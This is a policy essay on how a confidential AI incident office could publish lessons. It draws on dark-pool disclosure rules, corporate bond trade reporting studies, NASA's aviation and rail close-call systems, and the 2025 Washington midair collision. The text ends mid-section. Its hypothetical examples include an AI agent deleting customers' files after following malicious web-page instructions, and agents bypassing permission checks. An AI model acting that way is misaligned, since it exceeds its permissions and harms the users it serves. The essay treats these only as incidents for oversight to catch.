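Since 1998, SEC rules called Regulation ATS have let dark pools operate without registering as exchanges if they meet certain conditions. One condition was to file a confidential description of the business, called Form ATS, which the SEC received but did not approve. Exchanges, by contrast, must publish their rules. In *Shedding Light on Dark Pools* (2015), SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar argued that customers in the enforcement cases had lacked crucial information about how the pools worked and their operators' conflicts of interest.

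The SEC replaced the confidential form for pools that trade listed shares with a public one, Form ATS-N, in the SEC's *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018). Each pool must disclose:

- who operates it, and whether the operator or its affiliates trade there;
- who may join, whom the operator can exclude, and whether some customers get services that others don't;
- how it handles orders, including how it sorts customers into categories, where it sends orders and which price data it uses;
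- how it protects customers' trading information, and which employees and outside firms can see it.

Answering the first item honestly would have exposed Pipeline's subsidiary. The third item covers Barclays' ratings, and the fourth covers eBX's contractor. Customers' orders remain confidential, and the 2018 rules require each pool to write down its safeguards for protecting them. The public can therefore learn that a pool's technical staff have access to orders, but not what those orders are.

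The SEC reviews each form and can declare it ineffective after giving the operator notice and a chance to be heard. The pool then can't rely on its exemption from registering as an exchange. Mondaq's *SEC tightens alternative trading platform oversight* explains that the SEC can do this if, for example, the form reveals that the pool is breaking securities law. Operators must amend the form at least 30 days before a material change, and promptly correct anything they discover was wrong when filed.

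The SEC considered a version of the new form that only it would see. It chose to make the form public so that customers could compare pools before sending orders to them, and to improve its own oversight. It also considered banning operators and their affiliates from trading in their own pools. A ban would have dealt with Pipeline's conflict of interest more directly, but the SEC chose to require disclosure instead.

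Barclays' *FAQs* (2026) still directs institutional clients to the form to find out which employees can see their trading information. The SEC (2025) withdrew a 2022 proposal that would have extended Regulation ATS to platforms for government securities. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the rule that stops dark pools and other venues from trading at prices worse than the best public quote, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026). If the SEC drops the rule, customers will have one less protection against bad prices and will depend more on what a pool discloses about how it sets prices.

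### Public forms can still be wrong

The part of Form ATS-N on how a pool operates has 26 items, and few customers are likely to read them all. That matters less if customers use the form as a reference, as Barclays' clients do. Every pool answers the same questions, so a broker who cares only about affiliates' trading can compare that answer across pools.

A more serious problem is that a public form can be false for years. Liquidnet, which runs two dark pools for shares, stated on its forms that employees could get access to customers' data only after a manager affirmed that the access would not harm customers and that the firm had told customers about that type of access. The forms also stated that supervisors had to certify each month that their staff's use of the data complied with company policy. Managers and supervisors did neither, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet,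 Inc* (2025). Liquidnet also told customers that a special committee would review new uses of their data. The committee had disbanded in 2021, but Liquidnet kept describing it until its new owner's internal auditors noticed in 2023.

Liquidnet's published forms were inaccurate from 2019 to 2024. Customers often asked the firm how it protected their information, and its answers were also inaccurate. Liquidnet reported one of the faults to the SEC, and paid the agency $5 million for these failures and for poor credit controls. Its bond platform, which still files the confidential Form ATS, also described employees' access incorrectly. Publication did not make Liquidnet's forms accurate, but it gave customers written promises that they could hold the firm to once the inaccuracies became known.

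Published statistics can also be wrong if nobody checks them. Finance Magnates' *FINRA Censures TP ICAP's Liquidnet for Misclassifying 67 Million Orders* reports that Liquidnet published inaccurate figures for six years on how well it filled orders, and that a coding error led UBS to publish 41 inaccurate reports for its dark pool.

Penalties have not ended the problem. Bill Singer, who publishes BrokeAndBroker, dismissed the Barclays settlement as "check-book regulatory diplomacy" that would deter nobody. Liquidnet's record gives that view some support. The SEC (2014) charged the firm with misusing customers' confidential information in its marketing more than a decade before the 2025 case. Langton (2026) reports in *ATS sanctioned over trade info leakage* that Liquidnet's Canadian arm paid C$600,000 in April 2026 because employees of foreign affiliates had been able to see confidential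 orders.

### What an incident office could publish

Under the 2018 rules, a dark pool can keep every order secret but must publish how it treats orders and who can see them. An AI incident office could likewise publish how it handles reports and who can see them while keeping the reports themselves secret, even under a confidentiality clause like California's.

The office could start by publishing its criteria for which events developers must report and when it will warn other developers about one. The criteria should include any exceptions, because Barclays' customers knew about its rating system but not that Barclays changed some ratings by hand. eBX's subscribers needed a list of who had access to their information, and the office could likewise list every agency, contractor and type of employee with access to the reports, and say whether any of them also work for AI developers.

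Counts of incident reports are useful only if the office breaks them down. In March 2006, Pipeline announced a record day's trading and credited it to customers finding each other. In fact, trading between customers had fallen from the day before, and Pipeline's subsidiary accounted for the whole increase. An incident office could mislead people in the same way without meaning to. Suppose reports rise from 50 to 80 in a year, but 45 of the 80 come from one developer that filed none the year before. Everyone else's reports have fallen from 50 to 35. Publishing the number of developers that filed reports, and the largest developer's share, would reveal the change. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office might have to publish some of these figures as ranges or yearly totals to avoid identifying anyone.

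Response times have the same problem as Pipeline's measure of a fair price, because the result depends on when measurement starts. If a developer discovers a fault on 1 March and reports it on 15 March, and the office warns other developers on 25 March, the office can claim a response time of 10 days, even though the other developers were exposed for 24 days after the fault was discovered. The office should publish both figures.

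A confidential AI incident reporting system should explain why it withholds information. The SEC's Liquidnet order is a good example. The SEC required Liquidnet to write a report on fixing its problems and decided to keep the report confidential, partly because publication might discourage cooperation. The order itself is public, so anyone can read that the report exists, why it is confidential, and that a court or the SEC can release it.

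Published rules would put less pressure on an incident office than they do on a dark pool. Investors who distrust a pool can trade elsewhere, and Aguilar noted that nine large asset managers had set up a pool of their own. A developer with a legal duty to report couldn't switch to another office, and people harmed by an AI system would have no business to withdraw from the office.

The office would also need someone to check its claims. The SEC can inspect a dark pool's records and compare them with its public form. In a regulator-only system, the regulator keeps the secrets, so another body would have to do the checking, such as a public auditor with access to the reports. The office's staff would need a protected way to raise concerns with that body, since insiders helped expose what Barclays was doing.

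## Corporate bond trades that the regulator saw before the public did

The American corporate bond market from July 2002 to early 2005 is the closest case in finance to a test of regulator-only reports. A corporate bond is a loan to a company that investors can sell to one another. Dealers had to report almost every trade to regulators, but the public could see only some of them. Economists could therefore compare bonds whose trades were published with similar bonds whose trades only the regulator saw.

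Before 2002, an investor who wanted to sell a bond usually had to ask dealers for a price. Customers paid for trading through the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. With no public record of recent trades, they had little way of knowing whether an offer was fair. *Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2004), a working draft by SEC economists and a former colleague, estimated that buying and then selling $20,000 of bonds in 2003 cost an average of 1.38%, or $276, compared with less than $80 for a share trade of that size.

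Larger bond trades cost proportionately less. Buying and selling $200,000 of bonds cost 0.54%. In the stock market, costs usually rise with order size because of market impact. Edwards and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to secrecy, since institutions that trade every day know roughly what a bond is worth and small investors don't.

### Publication in stages

NASD, the brokers' regulator that became FINRA in 2007, launched the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE) on July 1, 2002, and gave dealers 75 minutes to report each trade. Publication depended on a bond's size and credit rating. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade, and riskier ones are high-yield. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) gives the stages of publication as follows.

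| Date | Bonds whose trades became public | Number of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Investment-grade issues of at least $1 billion, and 50 high-yield bonds | About 520 |
| March and April 2003 | Issues of at least $100 million rated A- or higher, and 120 bonds rated BBB | About 4,650 in total |
| October 2004 | Almost all other investment-grade bonds | 9,558 more |
| February 2005 | High-yield bonds, with a delay for some large trades | 3,016 more |

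NASD went slowly because people disagreed about how publishing trades would affect the market. Arthur Levitt of the SEC had predicted that publication would attract more investors and so more trading. The Bond Market Association, which represented dealers, warned that it would damage trading in riskier and less active bonds. Dealers might refuse to hold those bonds if publication reduced their earnings from them.

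### Ninety pairs of bonds

To find out who was right, NASD asked three independent economists to design an experiment. They picked 90 pairs of BBB-rated bonds, each pair from the same industry and similar in age, time to maturity and how often they traded (Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri 2006, *Transparency and Liquidity*). The economists chose one bond from each pair at random, and NASD began publishing its trades on April 14, 2003. Dealers kept reporting trades in the other bond only to NASD.

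Trading costs fell for both groups over the next ten months, but they fell further for the published bonds except in the largest trades. For trades of 101 to 250 bonds, the extra fall was 38 or 22 cents per $100 of face value, depending on the method used to estimate costs. A bond usually has a face value of $1,000, so a customer who bought and later sold 200 of them saved an extra $760 or $440. For trades of more than 1,000 bonds, worth about $1 million, the extra fall was not significant under one method.

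Publication neither increased nor reduced trading, though Levitt had expected an increase and the dealers had feared a decrease. It also had no detectable effect on costs in a separate group of 30 bonds that rarely traded. There may have been too few trades to measure a change, or two-week-old prices may not help much in bargaining.

NASD had complete records for both bonds in each pair and could have investigated a dealer who overcharged customers in either. Customers still did better when they could see the prices themselves. But NASD didn't use its records to advise customers trading the unpublished bonds. The experiment therefore compares publication with a regulator that keeps what it learns to itself. An AI incident office that warned other developers might do better than such a regulator.

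### Savings in the rest of the market

*Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2007), which studied nearly all trades from January 2003 to January 2005, similarly found that trading costs dropped when TRACE began publishing a bond's prices. An earlier draft of the paper put the saving at about five hundredths of a percent of the amount traded. Investors traded about $2 trillion of bonds whose prices were not published in 2003, so publishing all prices would have saved them at least $1 billion a year.

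Edwards and colleagues thought the true figure was higher, because many investors had not yet learned to use the data. Most small investors couldn't get the last price from their broker when they placed an order. A public archive of AI incidents could also be underused if developers have no routine for checking it.

Publication may also have helped people trading other bonds. In *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2005) compared large institutions' trading costs before and after TRACE began. Costs fell by about 50% for bonds with published trades and by about 20% for bonds whose trades stayed unpublished. They attribute the 20% drop to a spillover from the published trades. For example, if two car makers are about equally risky, a published price for one company's bond helps an investor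 judge an offer for the other's.

Dealers may instead have charged less because a regulator could now see their prices, which would favour regulator-only reports. They began reporting trades in the unpublished bonds to NASD on the same day that publication of the others began, and the SEC had asked for TRACE partly to detect misconduct. A comparison of costs before and after July 2002 can't separate the two explanations.

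Asquith and colleagues doubt that there was a spillover. They reanalysed insurance companies' trades, comparing bonds whose trades were published first with bonds whose trades were unpublished, and found no significant change in how much a bond's price varied within a day. But a spillover would benefit both groups, and this method cancels out any shared benefit. Their main estimate was also a fall of 25%, with a margin of error larger than the fall itself. A stronger objection to the spillover is that costs fell most for the bonds whose trades were published last. If the earlier stages had already helped those bonds a great deal, they should have had less left to gain.

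Published prices also helped people who weren't trading. Mutual funds have to state a value for every bond they hold, including those that haven't traded for weeks. One of the papers in FINRA's *TRACE Independent Academic Studies* found that these valuations became more precise as TRACE expanded. This is the closest parallel in the bond evidence to AI developers learning from each other's incidents, because the funds used information from trades they took no part in.

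### Did trading shrink?

Asquith and colleagues were the first to study every stage, using records that FINRA had originally kept from the public. They looked at pairs of trades in which a dealer bought some bonds and sold the same number within a week. Publication cut the cost of such a pair by an average of $241, or 18.5%. For high-yield bonds, it cut $924 out of $4,030. Variation in prices for the same bond on the same day, by the usual measure, also fell by 2.5% overall and 7.6% for high-yield bonds.

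The same study estimates that publication cut the number of trades in high-yield bonds by 71.1%, the most alarming figure about TRACE. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for savings. The average high-yield bond traded 0.332 times a day in the three months before publication and 0.315 times a day in the three months after, a fall of only 5%. Most of the estimated 71% comes from increased trading in the comparison group. That group included the very largest bonds, some of which traded more than 15 times a day, so even a modest change in their trading is large compared with the high-yield average of about a third of a trade a day.

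The estimated fall shrank to 0.3% when Asquith and colleagues left the largest bonds out of the comparison, and was 42% when they instead matched bonds by size, age and time to maturity. For trades under $100,000, the estimated fall was 192%, which is possible only if trading in those bonds would otherwise have at least almost doubled. The total value of high-yield bonds traded didn't change significantly in any of these comparisons. Some small trades may have disappeared, but the evidence doesn't establish how many.

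A later study, Lewis and Schwert's *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market-Making* (2021), compared bonds with the same rating and issue size, traded by the same dealer at the same time. It found that publication raised trading volume and that dealers traded with a wider range of partners. With one study finding no change, another finding fewer trades and a third finding more volume, it is hard to argue that publication severely reduced trading.

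Dealers did earn less. Lewis and Schwert estimate that their average profits fell by about 24%, although their risks fell by a similar proportion. Asquith and colleagues estimate that dealers lost up to $695 million a year in revenue, most of which went to customers as lower costs. In Bessembinder and Maxwell's survey in *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (2008), almost all dealers said that trading had become harder. They may have been sincere, but they had a financial reason to object to publication. Regulators should expect AI developers to have a similar motive when they argue that publishing incidents would harm the public.

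The more worrying drawback of publishing trades is that it may discourage research. The extra interest that a company pays on its bonds is a rough market forecast of whether it will default. Lewis and Schwert found that once a bond's trades were public, this forecast became less accurate over the following two years. They suggest that investors who research companies earn less when others can see and copy their trades, so they do less research. They also cite Chen and Lu, who found that bond analysts wrote fewer reports after TRACE began.

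The incentives are different for incident reports. A developer that finds a fault in its own system needs to understand it to fix it, even if competitors will later read the explanation for free. Publication is more likely to discourage developers from looking for faults that haven't yet caused trouble, because each one they found would mean another embarrassing report.

### Delaying or capping what the public sees

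NASD accepted one of the dealers' arguments, about large trades in bonds that few people want. Suppose a fund sells a dealer $20 million of a risky bond at $97 per $100 of face value, and the dealer hopes to resell it at $98 for a profit of $200,000. If everyone can immediately see the size and price of the trade, buyers know that the dealer has $20 million of bonds to sell. They might offer only $97.20, which would cut the dealer's profit to $40,000. A dealer who expects this will pay the fund less.

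TRACE dealt with this in two ways. The first was to delay publishing some trades in high-yield bonds, which NASD began doing in February 2005 (*Notice to Members 05-02*, 2005). The delay covered trades of more than $1 million in bonds that traded less than once a day on average. Trades in BB-rated bonds became public after two business days, and trades in lower-rated bonds after four. NASD ended the delay on January 9, 2006, and TRACE has since published trades as soon as it receives them, according to FINRA's *TRACE at 20*.

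The second, which still applies, was a cap on the published trade size. FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes* sets the cap at $5 million for investment-grade bonds and $1 million for the rest. The public immediately sees the price of a $20 million trade in a high-yield bond, but sees its size only as "1MM+". FINRA also publishes daily totals that include the full amounts, and releases the exact size of each trade after six months.

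Customers still seem to have benefited from publication despite the delay. Costs for high-yield trades of $1 million or more fell by about 20% after February 2005, even though many of those trades were eligible for delay. Asquith and colleagues also found no sign that traders made more large trades to take advantage of the delay. They did not test whether immediate publication would have raised costs for those trades, so their results can't show that the delay was necessary.

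Evidence from Europe, where rules similar to TRACE took effect in January 2018, suggests that it might be. Meli, Todorova and Diaz (2024) found that publication raised costs for large trades and for trades in older bonds. Dealers became less willing to buy such bonds outright and more often looked for another buyer first, so the seller had to wait. All three work for Barclays, a bond dealer, so they have an interest in the result, but the result fits the problem that the cap and the delay were meant to solve.

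Regulators are still adjusting how much the public sees and when. Markets Media reported that in 2019 FINRA proposed a trial of higher caps combined with a delay for the largest corporate bond trades, to see whether dealers would make more of them. FINRA's guide still lists the original caps. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2023) set out a similar combination for the most recently issued US government bonds, under which FINRA would publish individual trades at the end of the day and cap the published size of large ones.

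The European Union also lets firms delay publishing some bond trades. In May 2026, regulators there began allowing an additional delay for certain heavily traded government bonds. Firms can withhold the volume of a medium-sized trade in these bonds until the end of the day, under a decision announced by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026).

### Applying this to incident reports

Dealers had to report every trade to TRACE, so the share reported (r in the break-even condition) was about the same whether or not a trade became public. TRACE therefore provides evidence only about d, the share of reported lessons that others use, and that evidence favours publication. It can't show whether AI developers would report less if they expected publication.

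When two dealers traded with each other, both had to report the trade, so if one failed to report, the other's report would have no match. An AI incident may have no second witness, so regulators who want to publish incidents without losing reports would need another party with its own duty to report, such as a cloud provider or a business customer.

A bond price is also much simpler than an incident. A customer who sees that someone else received $98 for the same bond this morning can use that number immediately. An incident report may be 30 pages long and list several possible causes, and a developer with a different system has to work out whether any of them apply. The report may also help attackers, which isn't a risk with a bond price.

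An incident office could follow the bond rules by separating the useful parts of a report from the dangerous ones. Suppose an AI agent deletes customers' files after reading malicious instructions on a web page. The office could immediately publish the type of system, the type of failure and a capped measure of the harm, such as "more than 1,000 customers". It could hold back the method of attack, including the attacker's exact wording, until developers had fixed the weakness. Other developers would know at once to check how their agents treat instructions on web pages.

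The delay would need a final date. A bond dealer had two or four days to resell, and couldn't get more time by selling slowly. If an incident stays secret until the developer fixes it, a slow developer keeps it secret for longer. The office could set a limit of, say, 90 days, and require a public explanation for any extension.

Leaving out names would protect AI developers less than it protects dealers. Public TRACE data don't name the dealer in a trade, and with 2,639 dealers in the data that Asquith and colleagues used, it is usually hard to guess which one it was. There are so few frontier AI developers that a description of the product might identify one.

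FINRA's treatment of old records is easier to copy. In 2010 it released the trades it had earlier kept from the public, and in 2017 it added codes that let researchers follow each dealer without knowing its name. Most of what economists now know about TRACE comes from those releases. An incident office could keep its reports in a standard format from the start and later open them to researchers under similar conditions, even if it published little when the reports came in.

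The office could also run its own version of the 90-pair experiment. It could match similar reports of near misses, leave out any that would help attackers, and publish one report from each pair, chosen at random. After six months it could ask other developers whether they had found and fixed the same faults. If they had fixed many more of the published faults, confidentiality would be keeping them from learning from the unpublished reports. To test whether publication discourages reporting, the office would instead have to announce beforehand which kinds of near miss it would publish, then count the reports of each kind.

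## Aviation reports that stay confidential while their lessons are published

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. At the time, airlines had no system for passing such warnings to each other, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

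The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976 to fill that gap. Unlike regulator-only reporting, ASRS hides the reporter's identity even from the regulator and publishes accounts of what happened.

### How a report moves through ASRS

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. It launched a reporting programme in 1975 but recognised that pilots wouldn't trust an agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, a pilots' association. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement power over pilots, to receive the reports.

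Accascina, who wrote the CircleID essay on AI incidents, once filed a report after clipping the corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport. Another radio call had blocked the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". No harm resulted, but the same confusion could cause a collision another day.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explain what happens to a report like this:

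1. The pilot describes the event on a form and puts a name and contact details on a separate section, the identification strip.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up anything confusing.
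4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it to penalise the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, perhaps from radar, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

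- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get neither protection. NASA forwards them with the reporter's name attached, sending accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and crime reports to the FAA and the Department of Justice. ASRS is therefore a system for near misses and minor violations. State AI laws promise confidentiality for critical safety incidents, many of which are closer to the events that ASRS excludes.

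### What the public receives

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the paperwork involved, estimates about 126,000 a year. Airlines forward 107,100 of those, or 85%, from their own reporting systems. So the airline usually already knows about the event, and NASA's main contribution is to pass the lesson to everyone else, which nobody did in 1974. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

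NASA publishes only some of the reports it receives. Fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, a guide to the data. NASA assigns the rest a broad category, and they may still prompt an alert. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Its monthly bulletin, CALLBACK, prints report excerpts with a short commentary, and people read it more than 1.5 million times a year.

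NASA's analysts decide which lessons the public can study in detail, and because they destroy the original reports, nobody can later check whether they missed something. That loss may be justified if it preserves pilots' trust. It would matter more in AI, where investigators might understand an agent's behaviour only after seeing the same pattern in several incidents. An AI incident office could keep the technical record after separating it from the reporter's identity.

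NASA can't order anyone to correct a hazard, but its alerts lead to fixes. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA revised a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented.

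ASRS tries to raise two terms in the break-even condition, the share of incidents that people report and the share of lessons that reach others. It can do both because a pilot's name is rarely part of the lesson. Other pilots need to know that two radio calls overlapped and what the crew misheard, but they don't need to know Accascina's identity.

### Why most railroads stayed out

NASA also runs a railway version of ASRS, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which began as a pilot in 2007. By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 American railroads had joined, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. Those 23 employed about 23% of eligible workers and included none of the seven largest freight railroads.

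Unlike ASRS, C3RS needs the employer's consent. The FAA could promise, without asking the airlines, not to fine pilots or suspend their licences. Railroad workers also need protection from discipline by their employers, so each railroad signs an agreement with the regulator and any unions involved. In it, the railroad gives up its power to punish workers for most of the close calls they report.

GAO asked 14 railroads why they did not take part, including all seven of the largest. They gave four main reasons:

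- Ten already had their own reporting systems.
- Six disliked the limits on discipline, and half of these worried that workers would file reports to escape punishment.
- Five said the information would arrive too late, because NASA waits at least 30 days before sending a report to the railroad, to protect whoever filed it.
- Five doubted that the system was really confidential. One small freight railroad said it had so few employees and incidents that it would be hard to hide who had reported.

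The most common reason, having an internal system, repeats the problem of 1974, because an internal system helps a railroad fix its own faults but doesn't warn anyone else. C3RS was not very good at warning outsiders either. NASA opened a public database of C3RS reports in 2021, but GAO found that most back issues of the C3RS newsletter were not on either agency's website. Members described their successful fixes at an annual meeting, but nobody wrote these up for the rest of the industry.

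After a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and released toxic gases, the largest freight railroads promised to join C3RS. Two and a half years later, none had fully joined, and talks between the railroads, unions and regulator had ended in an impasse, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. In August 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 participants. Norfolk Southern, which was running a pilot, was the only one of the largest freight railroads on the list. A bill in Congress would require the largest freight railroads and Amtrak to take part for two years, but the industry's main association opposes it, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

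Some evidence suggests that members benefit. CBS News reports that, in an analysis by the regulator, accidents and incidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railroads after they joined, compared with 3% elsewhere. But the members chose to join, and many carry passengers, so they may have improved for other reasons. Lessons have also spread between members. One railroad had its staff act out situations from C3RS reports as training, and others copied the idea.

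### Hiding one developer among a few

Wei and Heim have doubts about how well the aviation model would transfer to AI, because AI developers are few and compete fiercely, their staff lack unions, and the industry might capture the body that runs the system.

Rivalry matters because reports from one company help its competitors. Airlines compete too, but a crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether, so each airline has some interest in the others' safety. A serious AI incident could also damage the whole industry, but a smaller one may send customers to a rival.

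Unions matter because someone has to negotiate protection for employees who report. An AI engineer has no federal licence for a regulator to protect, and the main risk in reporting is losing a job. Without a union, job protection would have to come from a law or from the developer. Unions don't guarantee participation, though. Rail unions temporarily withdrew from C3RS during a dispute with Amtrak over contracts and discipline. In April 2016, while they were out, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe in Chester, Pennsylvania, and killed two workers. The NTSB said a programme like C3RS could have prevented the accident.

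Capture would mean that the body running the system came to serve the companies it was supposed to learn from. NASA receives reports from thousands of pilots, mechanics and cabin crew, and could manage without any one of them. A body that relied on five developers for nearly all its reports might hesitate to publish something that annoyed one of them.

It is also hard to hide which developer reported an incident when there are so few of them. If each detail in a published report ruled out half of the possible reporters, it would take about 17 details to identify one pilot among 100,000, but only three to identify one developer among five. A report that mentions a coding agent, a particular kind of memory and a product launch in March might be enough to identify the developer, especially for rivals who study each other's products.

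Those details are often the useful part. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain, including the agent's tools, permissions, memory and connections to other agents. Removing all these details would protect the developer, but other developers would struggle to tell whether their agents had the same weakness.

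An AI incident office could combine several similar incidents into one bulletin, or wait until more than one developer had reported the same fault. It could also collect reports from more kinds of people. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of airlines' collisions with wildlife are reported, helped by at least ten sources besides the main one. Reports from AI developers' business customers, cloud providers and contractors would make it harder to guess who had reported an incident, though not necessarily whose system had failed.

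If anonymity fails, the office could still protect developers by limiting how regulators use their reports. ASRS does this with its waiver, which applies even when the FAA knows who the pilot is. But in a comment on the CircleID essay, Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept a similar offer to AI companies. The FAA's conditions would also suit a company poorly, because a careful pilot can go five years without a recorded violation, but a developer whose systems handle millions of tasks a day might not. Lawmakers would probably find it easier to protect individual employees, the people ASRS was designed for.

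### Whether airlines learn from each other

Publishing a lesson helps only if other organisations change what they do. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analysed data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after accidents, including accidents at other airlines. The airlines also learned from near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not from those in which it was unclear.

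Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, found that airlines learned more when earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes than when the causes were similar. This mainly benefited specialist airlines. Varied causes seem to have led airlines to search more thoroughly for explanations, whereas a run of similar errors was easier to blame on the crew.

Neither study tested ASRS, and accidents attract far more attention than a paragraph in a newsletter. Their results still suggest that an AI incident office should explain how a near miss could have ended badly. If it reports only that a permission check stopped an agent from deleting a customer's files, readers may conclude that the safeguards worked. They may take more notice if they also learn that the check had been in place for only a week.

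### The 2025 collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided at night about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a published route along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one of the runways. According to the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), a helicopter that followed the east bank at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

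There had been warnings for years. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented what the NTSB found when it searched the various sources of safety data:

| Evidence of risk near the airport | Average frequency |
|---|---|
| Reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Cockpit alarms telling airline crews to take evasive action | 15 a month |
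| Aircraft within 500 feet of each other | 5.6 a month |
| Aircraft within 1,000 feet of each other | 65.6 a month |
| Aircraft within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

Homendy reports 348 encounters within 500 feet and 4,067 within 1,000 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. The monthly averages imply about 62 months of data, so some months are probably missing. Early news coverage, including FlightGlobal's, gave a much larger figure of 15,214 "close-proximity events" between October 2021 and December 2024. That is 390 a month, which matches the widest definition in the table.

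People reported only a small part of the close encounters shown in radar data. About 67 a year were within 500 feet, and 18 reports a year would cover little more than a quarter of those even if every report concerned one. But the reports helped explain why aircraft came so close. They described many of the problems that investigators later found in the accident, including poor radio communication, helicopters flying too high and one controller doing two jobs.

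This evidence could have shown the FAA the danger, but nobody there combined it. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not use some of its systems to count them. Officials reviewed near-collisions one at a time, according to Gizmodo. Each had ended safely, so a reviewer could close the case without noticing that there were hundreds like it. The FAA's rules called for a yearly review of helicopter routes, which might have revealed the pattern, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one for this area.

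Other organisations each had only part of the evidence. Helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners' cockpits. The Army's safety records showed no near misses around the airport, and the Army did not routinely analyse its helicopters' flight data, so it missed how often they flew too high. About half of all helicopters on the route exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once. The FAA requires airlines to share information about hazards, but its guidance did not require the same of its own air traffic organisation.

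A helicopter working group proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them. A contractor who checked the control tower's work told the tower's manager about possible conflicts with the helicopter routes. Price also found that air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Controllers had grown used to handling heavy traffic by relying on pilots to see and avoid each other, a habit a manager described to investigators as "just make it work".

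NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently or act on it in time. The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to review routes and data and to act on recommendations.

Sending incident reports to an authority therefore doesn't ensure that it will respond. In this case, no person or body had a duty to count the warnings and reply to them. Confidentiality wasn't the main obstacle, because the FAA had radar data whether or not anyone filed a report. Publication might not have been enough either, since ASRS was one of the systems the NTSB searched, and anyone can read its database.

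The NTSB, by contrast, makes its own recommendations publicly and grades the response to each one. On March 11, 2025, it urged the FAA to close the dangerous stretch of the route whenever that runway was in use. The FAA had already restricted flights around the airport after the crash, and three days after the recommendation it removed the stretch from its charts. The NTSB graded this response as going further than requested.

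An AI incident office could use a similar procedure without publishing the original reports. If it received three reports of agents bypassing the same kind of permission check, it could publish a warning and require every frontier developer to explain publicly within 60 days how it had responded to the problem. Because every developer would have to answer, a reply would not reveal which ones had filed the reports.

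## Medical device malfunctions reported to the FDA but kept from the public

For about twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions in a form that did not appear in its database of faulty medical devices, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Hardly anyone outside the agency knew. Doctors who searched MAUDE had no warning that reports were missing, whereas pilots who use NASA's public database can find out that it holds only a sample of the reports.

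### Why the FDA kept a second set of reports

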